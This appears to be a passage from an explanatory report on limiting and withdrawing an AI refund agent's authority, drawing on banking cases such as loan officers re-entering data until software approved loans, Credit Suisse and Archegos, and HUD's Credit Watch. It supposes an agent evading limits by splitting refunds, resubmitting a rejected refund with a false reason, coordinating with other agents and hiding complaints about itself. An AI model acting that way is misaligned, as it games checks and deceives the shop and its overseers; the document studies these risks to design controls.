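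Banks have also limited their own growth to stay below a threshold. The Community Reinvestment Act encourages US banks to lend in poorer areas. From 1995, banks with less than $250 million in assets faced simpler tests and an examination every five years instead of every two. Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022), in *Strategically Staying Small*, counted how many banks were just below $250 million each year from 1996 to 2004. Over the whole period they found about 600 more cases than expected, counting each bank once for every year it was there. Using a second method, they estimated the excess at 410.

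The threshold is the most likely cause, because banks didn't bunch below $250 million before the reform, nor at $150 million or $350 million after it. The bunching also disappeared after 2005, when regulators simplified the tests for banks with assets between $250 million and $1 billion.

Banks that had between $200 million and $250 million in 1994 grew 4.4 percentage points a year more slowly after the reform than other banks of up to $350 million. They also rejected 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points more of the loan applications that the Act was meant to encourage. Staying below the threshold this way was legal, unlike splitting a purchase, and the banks really were as small as they reported, but the threshold still harmed some of the borrowers that the rules were supposed to help.

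The refund agent could do the same kind of harm by offering $99 to a customer who is owed $130. The payment is within the limit, and the customer may accept it to avoid a delay. Adding up refunds won't catch this because there is only one, so the shop has to compare the amount paid with the amount owed.

### Trying again until the software approves

If a limit is based on risk instead of size, people can get around it another way, by changing the facts the software uses to decide. In the mortgage study described earlier, Berg noticed loan officers doing this to avoid a risk manager. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examined the practice at a major European bank where software made the decision and officers could not override it.

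The study covers all 242,011 consumer loan applications at the bank between May 2008 and June 2010. An officer entered the applicant's details, and the software calculated a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using only hard information. The software rejected any application with a rating worse than the cut-off, but the officer could then change the details and ask for a new rating. Officers made 442,255 scoring attempts, an average of 1.83 per application, and scored one application 69 times.

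The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt. One risk management system kept every attempt, but most loan officers didn't know this, and the bank rarely looked at it. In the full record, 20% of attempts failed, compared with only 13% of applications in the official record.

One application from 4 May 2009, for a loan of €4,000, shows how this worked. The cut-off at the time was 11.

| Time | Recorded debts | Recorded monthly income | Rating | Result |
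|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €23,000 | €1,900 | 12 | Software rejects it |
| 4:14 pm | €23,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Software rejects it |
| 4:15 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Passes, but the officer rejects it |
| 4:15 pm | €19,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Software rejects it |
| 4:16 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | The bank makes the loan |

The officer might have had a good reason to correct €23,000 to €19,000, but going back to €10,000 less than a minute later is very hard to explain as a correction. Anyone who saw only the last attempt would see an ordinary application from a person with €10,000 of debts.

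#### What happened when the cut-off moved

On 1 January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because it was worried about the economy. The officers' sales targets stayed the same, although fewer applicants now qualified. Officers earned a bonus based partly on how much they lent, and the bank ranked them at least once a week.

The table shows the average number of attempts by the rating an application received on the first attempt.

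| First rating | Before 2009 (cut-off 14) | From 2009 (cut-off 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The number of attempts jumped between ratings 14 and 15 before 2009, and between 11 and 12 afterwards. An applicant with a first rating of 12 was no harder to describe in 2009 than in 2008, so the cut-off must account for most of the increase in attempts. About 16% of the applications that failed on the first attempt had passed by the last.

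Several attempts could still be honest corrections. Berg and colleagues reasoned that if they were, loans with many attempts should default no more often than other loans with the same final rating. This table compares default rates in the first 12 months.

| Loans | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All, before 2009 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| Rating 14, before 2009 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
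| All, from 2009 | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| Rating 11, from 2009 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

Extra attempts went with many more defaults only at the cut-off, where changing the details could turn a rejection into a loan. Before 2009 the difference in defaults at rating 12 was only about half a percentage point, and from 2009 there was practically none at rating 9. If the explanation were instead that people with complicated finances need more corrections and are also more likely to default, extra attempts should go with extra defaults at every rating.

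Other results suggest manipulation. Loans defaulted more often when the officer had made the attempts in quick succession, which left little time to check anything, and when the officer had reduced the recorded debts or costs. Officers needed a document to add income, but not to leave out a debt. The first rating predicted default, while later changes to it added no useful information.

In the published version of their paper, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) found manipulation among officers throughout the bank. Officers with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year. They estimate that the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity (its profit as a share of the owners' funds) by 1.5 percentage points.

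This matters for the refund agent because the shop's fixed rules also depend on what someone enters. If the payment system refuses a refund for an unwanted lamp because the 30-day return period has ended, the agent could resubmit the request with "arrived damaged" as the reason. It may not intend to deceive anyone, since an agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks might treat a rejection as an error to fix.

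Repeated attempts also weaken checks that sometimes make mistakes. If an AI model that examines photographs wrongly accepts 10% of doctored ones, and each attempt is independent, a customer who tries five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one accepted. The real figure would probably be lower because the model tends to repeat its decision on similar photographs, but the customer can send a different photograph each time.

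### Adding related actions together

The main defence against splitting is an aggregation rule, which compares the total of related actions with the limit. The hard part is deciding which actions are related. US banking law has detailed rules for this because it limits how much a bank can lend to one borrower. Those limits apply to the whole bank, not to individual loan officers, but the same tests would work for an officer's limit.

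A national bank generally can't lend one borrower more than 15% of its capital and surplus, according to an appeal decision from the OCC. It can lend another 10% if securities that are easy to sell fully cover the extra amount. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the limit is meant to prevent excessive loans to one person, or to related people who depend on each other financially, and to spread loans more widely.

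The combination rules, which the eCFR lists in section 32.5 of Title 12, set out when loans to different people count together. Suppose a bank has $50 million of capital and surplus, so its general limit is $7.5 million. It has already lent $6 million to Ann, and now Ben wants $4 million. The bank has to consider four main questions:

- **Who benefits from the money?** If Ben passes $2 million to Ann, that part counts as a loan to Ann too, which brings Ann's total to $8 million. It doesn't count if Ben uses the money to buy a warehouse from Ann in a genuine sale at arm's length.
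- **Where will the repayments come from?** If both depend on the rent from one shopping centre, and neither has other income that could repay the loan in full, the loans count together as $10 million.
- **Does one control the other?** If Ann controls Ben's company, the loans count together when at least half of one borrower's yearly income or spending comes from dealings with the other. Control alone isn't enough.
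- **Are they buying a business together?** If Ann and Ben are borrowing to buy a business and will own more than half of it, their loans for the purchase count together.

The regulator can also combine loans based on the facts of a particular case. Without that power, people could design loans to pass all four tests. A bank may also have to count a renewed loan toward its total if the regulator decides the bank renewed it to evade the limit.

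A looser cap applies to groups of companies. Loans to a parent and its subsidiaries don't automatically count as loans to one borrower, but together they can't exceed 50% of the bank's capital and surplus, which is $25 million in this example.

States have similar rules for their own banks. The Alabama State Banking Department (2023) tells banks to look for a common benefit, a common source of repayment and a common purpose when deciding which debts to add together.

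Under these rules, the time between two loans doesn't matter, because the limit applies to everything a borrower owes at once. A refund leaves no debt, so the shop has to choose a period over which to add up refunds. It should use the last 30 days rather than the calendar month, or a customer could collect $96 on 31 March and another $96 on 1 April. A longer period catches slower splitting but affects more honest customers.

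#### An aggregation rule for refunds

The shop could adapt the bank rules by limiting several refund totals, with stricter limits for refunds that are more closely linked. The amounts are only examples.

| Refunds that share | Total before staff review | Honest customers it may affect |
|---|---|---|
| An order | $100 | Someone who returns several items separately |
| A customer account, over 30 days | $150 | Someone who buys and returns a lot of clothes |
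| A payment card, over 30 days | $200 | A family with one card |
| A delivery address, over 30 days | $500 | People who live in the same block of flats |

The rule in the first row stops the agent from refunding one coffee machine in five parts. The rule in the third is the most effective against a customer with five accounts, because each refund has to be paid to someone. It is the direct-benefit test from banking law, under which a loan is attributed to the person who gets the money, even if the loan is in someone else's name.

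A purpose test is harder to apply. The 100 claims from the dropped pallet of lamps all have the same cause and, at $60 each, total $6,000, but sending them all to staff would delay refunds to people with broken lamps. A staff member could confirm the accident once and let the agent pay the claims on that delivery. If the courier has no record of an accident, 100 similar claims may be a sign of fraud.

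If 3% of the 900 small refunds a day would take a customer over one of these totals, aggregation would add 27 reviews a day, which would cost about $68 at $2.50 each. The rule would pay for itself if it prevented one invalid $480 refund a week.

The shop's task is easier than a bank's in one respect, because all refunds go through the same payment system, which can add them up before it pays. A bank may need to study company accounts to learn that two borrowers are connected. But identifying customers is harder for an online shop, because anyone can open another account, while banks have to establish who their borrowers are.

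### Records, audits and counts

An aggregation rule doesn't stop someone from changing the facts they report. The European bank's officers made only one loan for each application, so there was nothing to add together. Detecting what they did required a record of every attempt.

The shop should record every request the agent sends to the payment system, including rejected ones, with the time, amount and reason. It should still allow some corrections. Officers at the European bank averaged about 1.5 attempts even for the safest applicants, who passed easily, presumably because the officers had mistyped something or the applicant had changed the loan. A much higher number of attempts just beyond a cut-off is the warning sign.

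It would be safer still if a rejection ended the agent's part in the decision. When the payment system refuses a $480 refund, it can lock the order and pass the claim to staff with the original request attached. The agent then can't split the refund into five payments of $96 or resubmit it with a different reason. If the agent made an honest mistake, staff can correct it.

A record of attempts may become less useful once people know about it. Berg and colleagues found no sign that officers had manipulated the first attempt, as one would expect if the officers thought nobody would see it. If they had known about the record, they might have worked out which details would pass before entering anything. An AI agent can also do this before it sends a request. The shop should therefore take facts such as the delivery date and the price from its own records, and use the log of attempts as an additional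 check.

#### Random audits

The European bank checked a random sample of loan documents for accuracy, but officers still manipulated the details. One reason may be that an identity card and a salary certificate don't reveal a debt left out of the application. Like a track record, an audit needs evidence from a third party, such as the courier or the customer's card company.

One use of random audits is to estimate how common splitting is. If parts of split refunds make up 1% of payments, a random sample of 300 payments will probably include at least one, by the rule of three. But an auditor who looks only at that payment will probably miss the split, because a $96 refund looks normal on its own. The auditor also needs to see other payments to the same person, card and address.

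Splitting a claim makes a random audit more likely to include part of it. If auditors check 5% of payments at random, they have a 5% chance of picking a single $480 refund, but about a 23% chance of picking at least one of five $96 refunds. This helps them catch splitting only if they link the refund they pick to the other four.

#### Counting cases on both sides of the limit

The shop can look for bunching in its own refunds, but it needs to know how many refunds of each size to expect without the limit. A sudden peak below $100 could simply mean that the shop sells many $99 lamps. Palguta and Pertold had a similar problem because officials often rounded contract values, so they also compared the distribution with the one from before the reform. In *Discretion and political favoritism*, Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) also applied bunching methods to the 2012 and 2016 changes in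 the Czech thresholds.

Comparing payments just below the limit with those above it can suggest how someone is avoiding the limit. Suppose the shop used to pay 20 refunds a day between $90 and $100, and now pays 45. If refunds above $100 have fallen by 25 a day, the agent may be reducing single payments to fit the limit. If they have fallen by only five, about five small refunds have replaced each missing large one, which suggests splitting.

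Chance alone can move the daily number of large claims by ten or so when the average is 100, so the shop needs at least a month of data. It should also watch the total number of claims above the limit, because someone can split $480 into eight refunds of $60 without creating a peak near $100. The shop can use this count to decide whether to look for split refunds, but not to identify them.

### One limit for many AI agents

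An employee who splits a purchase has usually decided to make two payments instead of one, but an AI agent can split a task just by working as it normally does. Agents often divide a large job into smaller steps, and some start other AI agents, called sub-agents, to do some of those steps.

Suppose a customer returns five chairs that cost $96 each. The refund agent assigns each chair's refund to a separate sub-agent, which checks the delivery record and pays $96. Every sub-agent stays within its limit, and none sees the $480 total. The Anchorage cardholders who bought similar items on different days may have made a similar mistake. A rule against intentional splitting wouldn't help here, so the payment system should add the refunds together regardless of intent.

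The limit has to apply to the claim and the customer, not to each copy of the agent. If ten copies each had their own $100 limit, a customer could collect up to $1,000 by contacting them all. The same problem arises if one agent has several logins, or if a company owns two shops with separate payment accounts. A customer who buys from both could claim twice unless the accounts share a record.

A shared record isn't enough if several agents check it at the same moment. Five copies of an agent might all find that the customer's total is zero and each pay $96. To prevent this, the payment system has to process requests about the same customer one at a time, or set the money aside before it approves a payment. It would then count the $96 already committed when it checks the second request, and send that request to staff.

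The shop could instead divide the limit among five sub-agents, giving each $20. That would be safe even if they couldn't share a record, but none of them could refund a chair. Dividing works better for a large budget, such as $45,000 a day split across ten copies, though some copies may run out of money while others have plenty left.

AI agents that were supposed to be separate have coordinated with each other, so a shop should add up its agents' payments even if it has given them no way to communicate.

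Limits on other kinds of action also need to apply to totals. If an agent may delete up to 50 customer records without approval, it could delete 5,000 in 100 batches. The shop can catch this by counting the records all its agents delete in a day. Small actions that cause harm only in combination are harder to control. One agent might copy customers' addresses into a shared folder, and another might give a supplier access to the folder so the supplier can see the delivery schedule. The supplier can then see the addresses too, although neither agent sent them and no total exceeded a limit. To prevent this, the shop needs a check on the result, such as requiring a manager's approval before anyone outside the company can open a folder containing customer data.

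## Lowering and withdrawing authority

The proposal's seventh premise is that the delegator can withdraw authority in time to prevent serious loss. If the refund agent starts accepting doctored photographs, the shop has to notice, decide to act, and stop any refunds that the agent has approved but the payment system hasn't yet paid. Acting can be harder than noticing. One large bank watched a client exceed its limits for most of a year and did little about it.

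### Credit Watch

Under Credit Watch, whose procedures date from 1999, the US housing department (HUD) uses a formula to decide when too many of a lender's borrowers have stopped paying. The lender can then lose its authority to approve FHA-insured mortgages.

HUD's *Single Family Neighborhood Watch* (2024), a set of training slides, explains the calculation. Every quarter, HUD looks at the mortgages a lender approved that entered repayment in the past 24 months. It divides the share that are seriously delinquent or have led to an insurance claim by the same share for all FHA loans in the area that one HUD field office covers. In the slides' example, the lender's share is 1.47% and the area's is 2.33%, so the lender's "compare ratio" is 63%.

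Under HUD's *Approval status for lenders and mortgagees* (2021), a ratio above 150% puts a lender on Credit Watch status as a warning. Withdrawal requires a ratio above 200% and a lender rate above the national rate, according to HUD's July 2026 notice, *Credit Watch Termination Initiative; Terminations of Direct Endorsement (DE) Approval*.

The invented figures below show how this works if the national rate is 2%.

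| Situation | Area's rate | Lender's rate | Compare ratio | Can HUD withdraw authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 2% | 2.5% | 125% | No |
| Local recession | 5% | 6% | 120% | No |
| Careless lending | 2% | 5% | 250% | Yes |
| Very safe area | 0.5% | 1.2% | 240% | No, because 1.2% is below the national rate |

A fixed threshold of 4% would catch both the careless lender and the one in the recession. The ratio separates them because a recession raises both the lender's figure and the figure it is compared with, while carelessness mainly raises the lender's own.

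HUD sends the lender a notice before ending its authority. The lender has 30 days to ask for a meeting, where it can point to causes beyond its control, and HUD may then withdraw the notice. If the lender doesn't ask for a meeting, its authority ends 60 days after the notice.

The withdrawal covers only the areas where the lender did badly. Equity Prime Mortgage lost its authority in four areas in 2025, according to National Mortgage Professional's *HUD Curbs EPM's FHA Underwriting In Four Jurisdictions* (2025), and in seven in June 2026, including Chicago and Detroit. Acting area by area is fair when the cause is local, such as one bad branch. If the cause is a company-wide policy, the lender can go on making bad loans elsewhere until those fail too. Copies of an AI agent share their faults, so a shop that finds a fault in the copy working in its lamp department should check for it in every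 other department.

#### Weaknesses of a relative measure

HUD's *Revisions to FHA Credit Watch Termination Initiative* (2006) responds to several objections from lenders. One was that a lender could cross the threshold even if its own lending had not worsened. If its rate stays at 4% while the area's falls from 2.5% to 1.9%, its ratio rises from 160% to 211%. HUD replied that such a shift affects every lender in the area equally, and that a lender above the threshold still poses more risk to the insurance fund than its competitors.

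Another objection was that lenders who specialise in riskier borrowers look worse than they are. HUD left this for lenders to raise at the meeting. The shop would have the same problem if its agent handled missing parcels while staff handled broken lamps.

A less obvious weakness is that the area's average includes the lender's own loans. If the lender makes a share *s* of the loans and has a default rate of *r*, while its competitors have a rate of *q*, then

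compare ratio = *r* / [*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *q*]

A lender with a quarter of the area's loans could have three times its competitors' default rate and still be at exactly 200% of the area's average, which isn't enough for withdrawal. A lender with half the loans could never exceed 200%. The refund agent decides about 90% of the shop's claims, so its ratio to the shop's average could never exceed about 111%. The shop should compare the agent with staff alone, which means giving staff a random selection of small claims to decide.

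Lenders can also try to escape their record. The department's inspector general, HUD OIG, found that Credit Watch effectively identified branches with high default rates, but that one lender had closed a branch approaching the threshold and opened another in the same area. The evaluation found no sign that this was common. HUD's rules bar a lender from opening new branches in an area after it gets notice that it may lose its right to originate loans there, but a lender could still move before the notice. In the shop, a vendor could similarly rename a failing agent, so the record should be tied to the model and its instructions rather than to the agent's name.

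Credit Watch is slow because borrowers take months to default, HUD checks only once a quarter, and the notice period adds another 60 days. In those 60 days, the refund agent would decide 54,000 small claims. A lender deserves a hearing because it could lose its business, but the shop doesn't owe its agent one and can suspend it before investigating.

### Lending beyond authority at HBOS

A formula works only on loans that someone reports honestly. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2019), a manager at HBOS, a British banking group, lent beyond his authority for at least three years before the bank found out.

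Lynden Scourfield ran an office in Reading for business customers in financial difficulty. In March 2007 he personally managed 25 of them, with debts of £274 million. He had to submit credit papers for any loan beyond his own authority, but he sometimes approved such loans himself instead.

Scourfield made many of his customers hire a consultancy, Quayside Corporate Services, which then asked him to lend those customers more. A criminal trial later showed that the consultancy had given him money, holidays and other gifts in return.

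Several people had seen signs of trouble. At least five customers complained between 2004 and 2006, but many of the complaints went to Scourfield himself. When one company's director suggested that gifts had compromised Scourfield, the bank's solicitors demanded an apology. In 2006 an employee outside the office heard that a customer was paying Scourfield £3,000 a month, but had no proof and was too frightened to report it. The FCA found no evidence that any of these warnings reached senior management.

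The bank changed who oversaw the office in July 2006, and by the end of the year the rising debts on Scourfield's cases were causing concern. Staff from another regional office then reviewed a sample of files, which nobody had done there before. They reported on 22 February 2007 that some loans had no files and that lending limits lacked proper approval. Scourfield produced credit papers that he said dated from January 2006, but they mentioned later events. While he was on sick leave, the bank discovered a customer with an exposure of £115 million that he had never reported.

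The bank suspended Scourfield on 23 March, 29 days after the review, and he resigned in April. By the end of 2007 it had set aside £245 million for losses on his customers, some of whom might have failed anyway. Compensation to customers could reach another £115 million. The FCA fined Bank of Scotland, part of the group, £45.5 million for not being open about its suspicions of fraud. Scourfield went to prison, and the FCA banned him and three others from working in financial services.

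HBOS didn't know Scourfield was exceeding his authority, so it couldn't withdraw it, and much of what it did know came from him. The shop can avoid relying on its refund agent in the same way by sending complaints about the agent to a person, because an agent that handles complaints about itself might settle them without telling anyone. The shop also needs a payment system that enforces the agent's limit. Such a system might still not have been enough at HBOS, where one customer had passed loans on to at least 36 other businesses, which is a form of splitting.

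### Credit Suisse and Archegos

At Credit Suisse, by contrast, staff knew about the breaches and measured them every week. The bank's client Archegos Capital Management managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Archegos used swaps, contracts that let it gain or lose from changes in share prices without owning the shares. If the prices fell and Archegos couldn't pay, Credit Suisse would bear the loss. To reduce that risk, the bank required Archegos to deposit money, called margin.

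Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) presents the findings of the law firm Paul, Weiss, which investigated for the bank's board. The bank had two main limits for Archegos. It capped potential exposure, an estimate of the most it could lose in all but the most extreme 5% of cases, at $20 million, and the estimated loss in a stock market crash at $250 million.

| Date | Estimate | Limit | What the bank did |
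|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure above $200 million | $20 million | The trading business said it was comfortable with the margin |
| July 2020 | Crash loss of $828 million | $250 million | Staff discussed stricter margin rules but never adopted them |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure of nearly $530 million | $20 million | Staff doubted the estimate, because the method had changed in January |
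| September 2020 | Loss of nearly $500 million | $250 million | The bank had replaced the crash with a milder "Bad Week" |
| Early 2021 | Still above both limits | $50 million and $500 million | The bank had raised both limits |

The bank raised the limits while lowering Archegos's credit rating. The bank's guidance capped potential exposure at $10 million for clients with the new rating, so the $50 million limit needed an exception.

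Many people at the bank knew about the breaches. An analyst in the risk department complained that the business's own risk team wasn't controlling its clients, and the analyst's supervisor agreed. The head of that team had previously worked in sales and covered Archegos as a client. In September 2020 a committee of senior executives discussed Archegos but set no deadline for ending the breaches, and it didn't discuss Archegos again for nearly six months. The bank had created the committee because another fund's default that March had cost it $214 million. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos on 24 March 2021, two days before it defaulted.

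Credit Suisse had the contractual right to demand more margin from Archegos or end the swaps on any day, but it feared losing the client. When the risk department suggested asking for $1 billion, the business side objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked for $750 million and got $500 million, most of which Archegos already had on deposit there.

In February 2021 the bank's software engineers calculated that applying the margin rules for Archegos's other trades to its swaps would require $3 billion more in margin. The investigators found no evidence that the business shared this figure with the risk department. In March the committee decided to ask for $250 million if Archegos made no progress towards new margin rules. Meanwhile, Archegos asked for some of its deposits back. Every payment needed approval from both the business and the risk department,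 and between 11 and 19 March they approved payments totalling $2.4 billion.

Archegos's default cost Credit Suisse about $5.5 billion. The bank removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*. The loss was 22 times the original crash limit of $250 million, so staying within the limit might not have kept the loss below that amount, but Archegos's positions would have been much smaller.

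A breach of Credit Suisse's limit led only to a discussion, which anyone who wanted to keep the client could prolong. A breach should have a consequence that takes effect unless someone stops it, such as a ban on new swaps after five days above the limit. Raising the limit or choosing a gentler measure during a breach should require approval from outside the business.

The shop could slip in the same way. If the refund agent reaches its $45,000 daily cap every afternoon, the easiest response is to raise the cap to $60,000. Staff should first check a sample of claims to find out whether returns have increased or the agent has become too generous.

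### Actions approved under an old limit

Lowering a limit doesn't necessarily stop an action that the agent got approval for earlier. Shajari describes a way to do this by recalculating an AI agent's authority whenever relevant conditions change:

current authority = *F*(ceiling, conditions, evidence, claims, policy)

The system uses only evidence that is still valid and applies to present conditions to decide which claims about the agent are supported. It then applies the delegator's policy to those claims to set the agent's authority, which never exceeds the delegator's ceiling.

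The system also keeps a version number, which goes up by one whenever the agent's authority rises or falls. Every approved action carries the number that was current when the agent got approval. Just before the action takes effect, a checkpoint compares that number with the current one and rejects the action if they differ.

Shajari's example is a trading agent with an order waiting in a queue. The times and amounts here are invented.

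| Time | What happens | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The limit is $1 million, and an $800,000 order gets approval and joins the queue | 41 |
| 10:02 | New evidence lowers the limit to $500,000 | 42 |
| 10:03 | The order reaches the checkpoint, which rejects it because it carries version 41 | 42 |
| 10:04 | The agent asks again, and the system refuses because $800,000 is above the limit | 42 |

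A simpler system would check only whether the order had approval, and would let it through. It might do so even if it also checked for policy changes, because nobody changed the policy here.

The checkpoint would also reject a $300,000 order from version 41, even though it is within the new limit. The agent would have to request approval again and would probably get it. If authority changed every few minutes, these repeated requests could slow everything down. An optional second version number covers conditions that affect one action but not the agent's overall authority. For example, if a manager withdraws approval for one refund, the payment system can reject that refund without making the agent resubmit the others.

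HUD handles pending cases differently. A loan that a lender approved before losing its authority can still get insurance, because the borrower may already be relying on the loan. If the lender hasn't yet approved a loan, it can pass the case to another lender. The shop could combine the two approaches. An approved refund that the customer doesn't know about can go back for a new decision. If the agent has already promised the customer the refund, a member of staff should decide whether to pay it, because cancelling it would break a promise made in the shop's name.

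#### What the trading test leaves open

Shajari tested the design with a trading agent and a simulated broker. In the test scenarios, the system reduced the agent's authority when the evidence supporting it stopped applying, and restored that authority when the evidence applied again. Irrelevant changes did not affect the agent's authority, and the system rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker.

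These tests show that the software can follow its rules in one kind of work, but not that it would prevent losses with real money or suit refunds or medical records. The system also needs information about a change before it can respond. If nobody reports that the courier's damage records have become unreliable, the version number stays the same and the refunds continue.

An old action can also succeed if the limit falls after the checkpoint compares the numbers but before the payment goes out. To prevent this, the payment system would have to check and pay in a single step that nothing can interrupt, which the tests didn't cover.

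The design would also have done little to stop Credit Suisse, because it takes the delegator's policy as an input. If authorised staff had replaced the crash scenario with the milder one, the system would have recalculated Archegos's limit and accepted more trades. The system can enforce a decision to withdraw authority, but people can avoid making that decision by changing the policy.

### Automatic demotion

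Credit Suisse's staff kept finding reasons to wait when its figures showed a need to act. Automatic demotion removes that choice. In *The Digital Apprentice*, an AI agent loses a level of autonomy for a skill when the share of its work that people correct rises above a threshold, or when its uncertainty about unfamiliar requests becomes too great. To regain the level, it has to meet the conditions for promotion again and get a new authorisation from a person.

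Demoting the agent quickly and restoring its authority slowly makes sense, because an unnecessary demotion mostly takes up staff time, while an undeserved restoration can lose the shop money it won't recover. But an overly sensitive trigger wastes a lot of staff time. Suppose staff check 100 random refunds a day. The agent normally makes mistakes in 1% of cases, and a fault would raise this to 5%.

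| | Demote after 4 mistakes in a day | Demote after 6 mistakes in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm on a normal day | 1.8% | 0.05% |
| Average time between false alarms | About 54 days | About 5 years |
| Chance of catching the fault on its first day | 74% | 38% |
| Average time to catch the fault | 1.3 days | 2.6 days |

A false alarm costs $2,250 if it sends one day's 900 small refunds to staff. At that rate, false alarms would cost about $15,000 a year under the four-mistake rule and about $440 under the six-mistake rule. A real fault causes an extra 36 mistakes a day, at $40 each. The six-mistake rule takes longer to catch the fault, which adds about $1,800 in losses. The four-mistake rule is therefore worth its cost only if the agent develops more than about eight such faults a year.

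If an alarm only lowered the agent's limit from $100 to $50, staff would have fewer refunds to review than under a full suspension, so the shop could use a more sensitive trigger. It could reserve full suspension for six mistakes or a single very serious one.

Chance affects small groups most. If a lender has made only 50 loans in an area where 2% default, three defaults give it a compare ratio of 300%. Even if its loans are no riskier than average, it has about an 8% chance of three or more defaults. The same applies to the refund agent's rarer kinds of claim, so the shop may need to combine several weeks of claims before it can judge a rate.

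People could also set off the trigger deliberately. A group of customers might send many doctored photographs to get the agent suspended, then make larger claims while staff are overwhelmed. The shop should therefore keep the usual limits on customers and payment cards during a demotion.

#### Restoring the limit

HUD makes a lender wait at least six months before it can apply to regain its authority. The lender must also hire an independent accountant to find out why its loans failed, and show that it has carried out a plan to correct the causes.

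A refund agent could be ready much sooner than six months, but the shop should still ask what went wrong. *The Digital Apprentice* distinguishes between an agent that has got worse, an expert whose methods have changed and a scoring system whose standards have moved. If the agent has got worse, the shop might return to an earlier version. If the shop has changed its returns policy, the agent needs new instructions. If staff have become stricter, the shop has to recalculate the old scores before comparing them with the new ones.

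A good record after demotion may not show that the fault is gone. An agent with a $20 limit might decide thousands of claims correctly because it no longer handles the expensive items whose photographs it had misjudged. Staff should test the repaired agent on the claims it got wrong and on similar ones it hasn't seen.

Unlike *The Digital Apprentice*, Shajari's design can restore authority automatically when the evidence supports it again. Automatic restoration is reasonable when the problem came from outside the agent and is clearly over, such as a courier's tracking service that went offline for an hour. When the agent itself made the mistakes, a person should approve the restoration.

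### How quickly an AI agent can be stopped

A vendor can stop software much faster than a bank can dismiss a manager. Suppose the refund agent's vendor can stop every copy within 35 seconds of an order.

The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. HBOS took 29 days after the review to suspend Scourfield, and Credit Suisse had about 11 months between the first large breaches and the default. A faster switch would have helped neither bank, because most of the delay was in noticing the problem or deciding what to do.

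The refund agent normally pays 900 refunds a day, or one about every 96 seconds, so 35 seconds is very little. But if a fault made its copies pay ten $100 refunds a second, they would pay out $35,000 in the 35 seconds after the order. If someone took five minutes to notice the fault, the total would be $335,000. The $45,000 daily cap would stop the payments after 45 seconds, before anyone had noticed. Caps and automatic triggers therefore have to handle the fastest failures.

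Stopping a model's output doesn't stop everything the model has started. A scheduled payment can still go out, and a program the agent launched on another computer may keep running. The shop needs to be able to cancel the agent's passwords and block its requests in the payment system. It can do that without waiting for the vendor to switch off the model.

#### Actions that nobody can undo

Withdrawing authority prevents future actions but can't reverse completed ones. Credit Suisse couldn't recover the $2.4 billion it had returned to Archegos a week before the default. HUD must still honour its insurance on loans that a lender approved before losing its authority, unless there was fraud or misrepresentation.

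The shop can give itself time by delaying actions it couldn't reverse. If the payment system holds card refunds above $50 for 24 hours, staff have a day to notice a problem, and a check like Shajari's can reject the waiting payments once the limit falls. When the agent deletes a customer's record, the system could hide it at once and erase it 30 days later. Holding refunds would make customers wait longer, so the shop might pay long-standing customers immediately and hold only refunds to new accounts.

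The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to detect a problem. A 24-hour hold doesn't help if the warehouse needs five days to open a returned box and find it empty. In such cases, the shop should wait for the evidence before paying or accept the loss as part of the limit. Some actions can't wait and can't be reversed, such as an emergency instruction to a chemical plant. Stopping the agent quickly offers little protection there, so someone has to decide beforehand whether it should have that authority.

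### When the delegator depends on the agent

Credit Suisse could have ended its swaps with Archegos, but as the positions grew, doing so became harder and the bank had more to lose. By January 2021 Archegos estimated that selling everything would take between two weeks and a month. The bank would also have lost a valuable client.

HUD can withdraw a lender's authority more easily because other lenders in the area can take over its unfinished cases. Borrowers face some delay, but they can still get mortgages.

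A shop may have no such replacement for its refund agent. Staff would need 75 hours to review each day's 900 small claims, which is a day's work for about ten people. Suppose the shop has kept only two staff, who can together review 180 claims a day and already spend more than half their time on the 100 larger ones. If the agent stops, the backlog grows by 820 claims a day and reaches 4,100 after five days. A manager who expects this will want to be very sure the agent is at fault before stopping it, and may keep it running while the evidence builds up.

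The shop can make stopping the agent less disruptive by preparing a simpler way to handle claims. It could use fixed rules to pay refunds automatically when the courier has recorded the damage or the warehouse has scanned the returned item. If those rules settled 540 of the 900 small claims, about five people could review the remaining 460 claims, including the larger ones. The shop could train employees from other departments to help for a few days. A second AI agent might also take some of the work if it doesn't share the first one's fault.

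The shop should test these arrangements by switching the agent off for a day every few months. Reviewing all 900 small claims by hand would cost $2,250 in staff time, so four test days a year would cost at most $9,000. If staff can't keep up on a quiet day, the shop should give the agent fewer claims or keep more staff until they can keep up.
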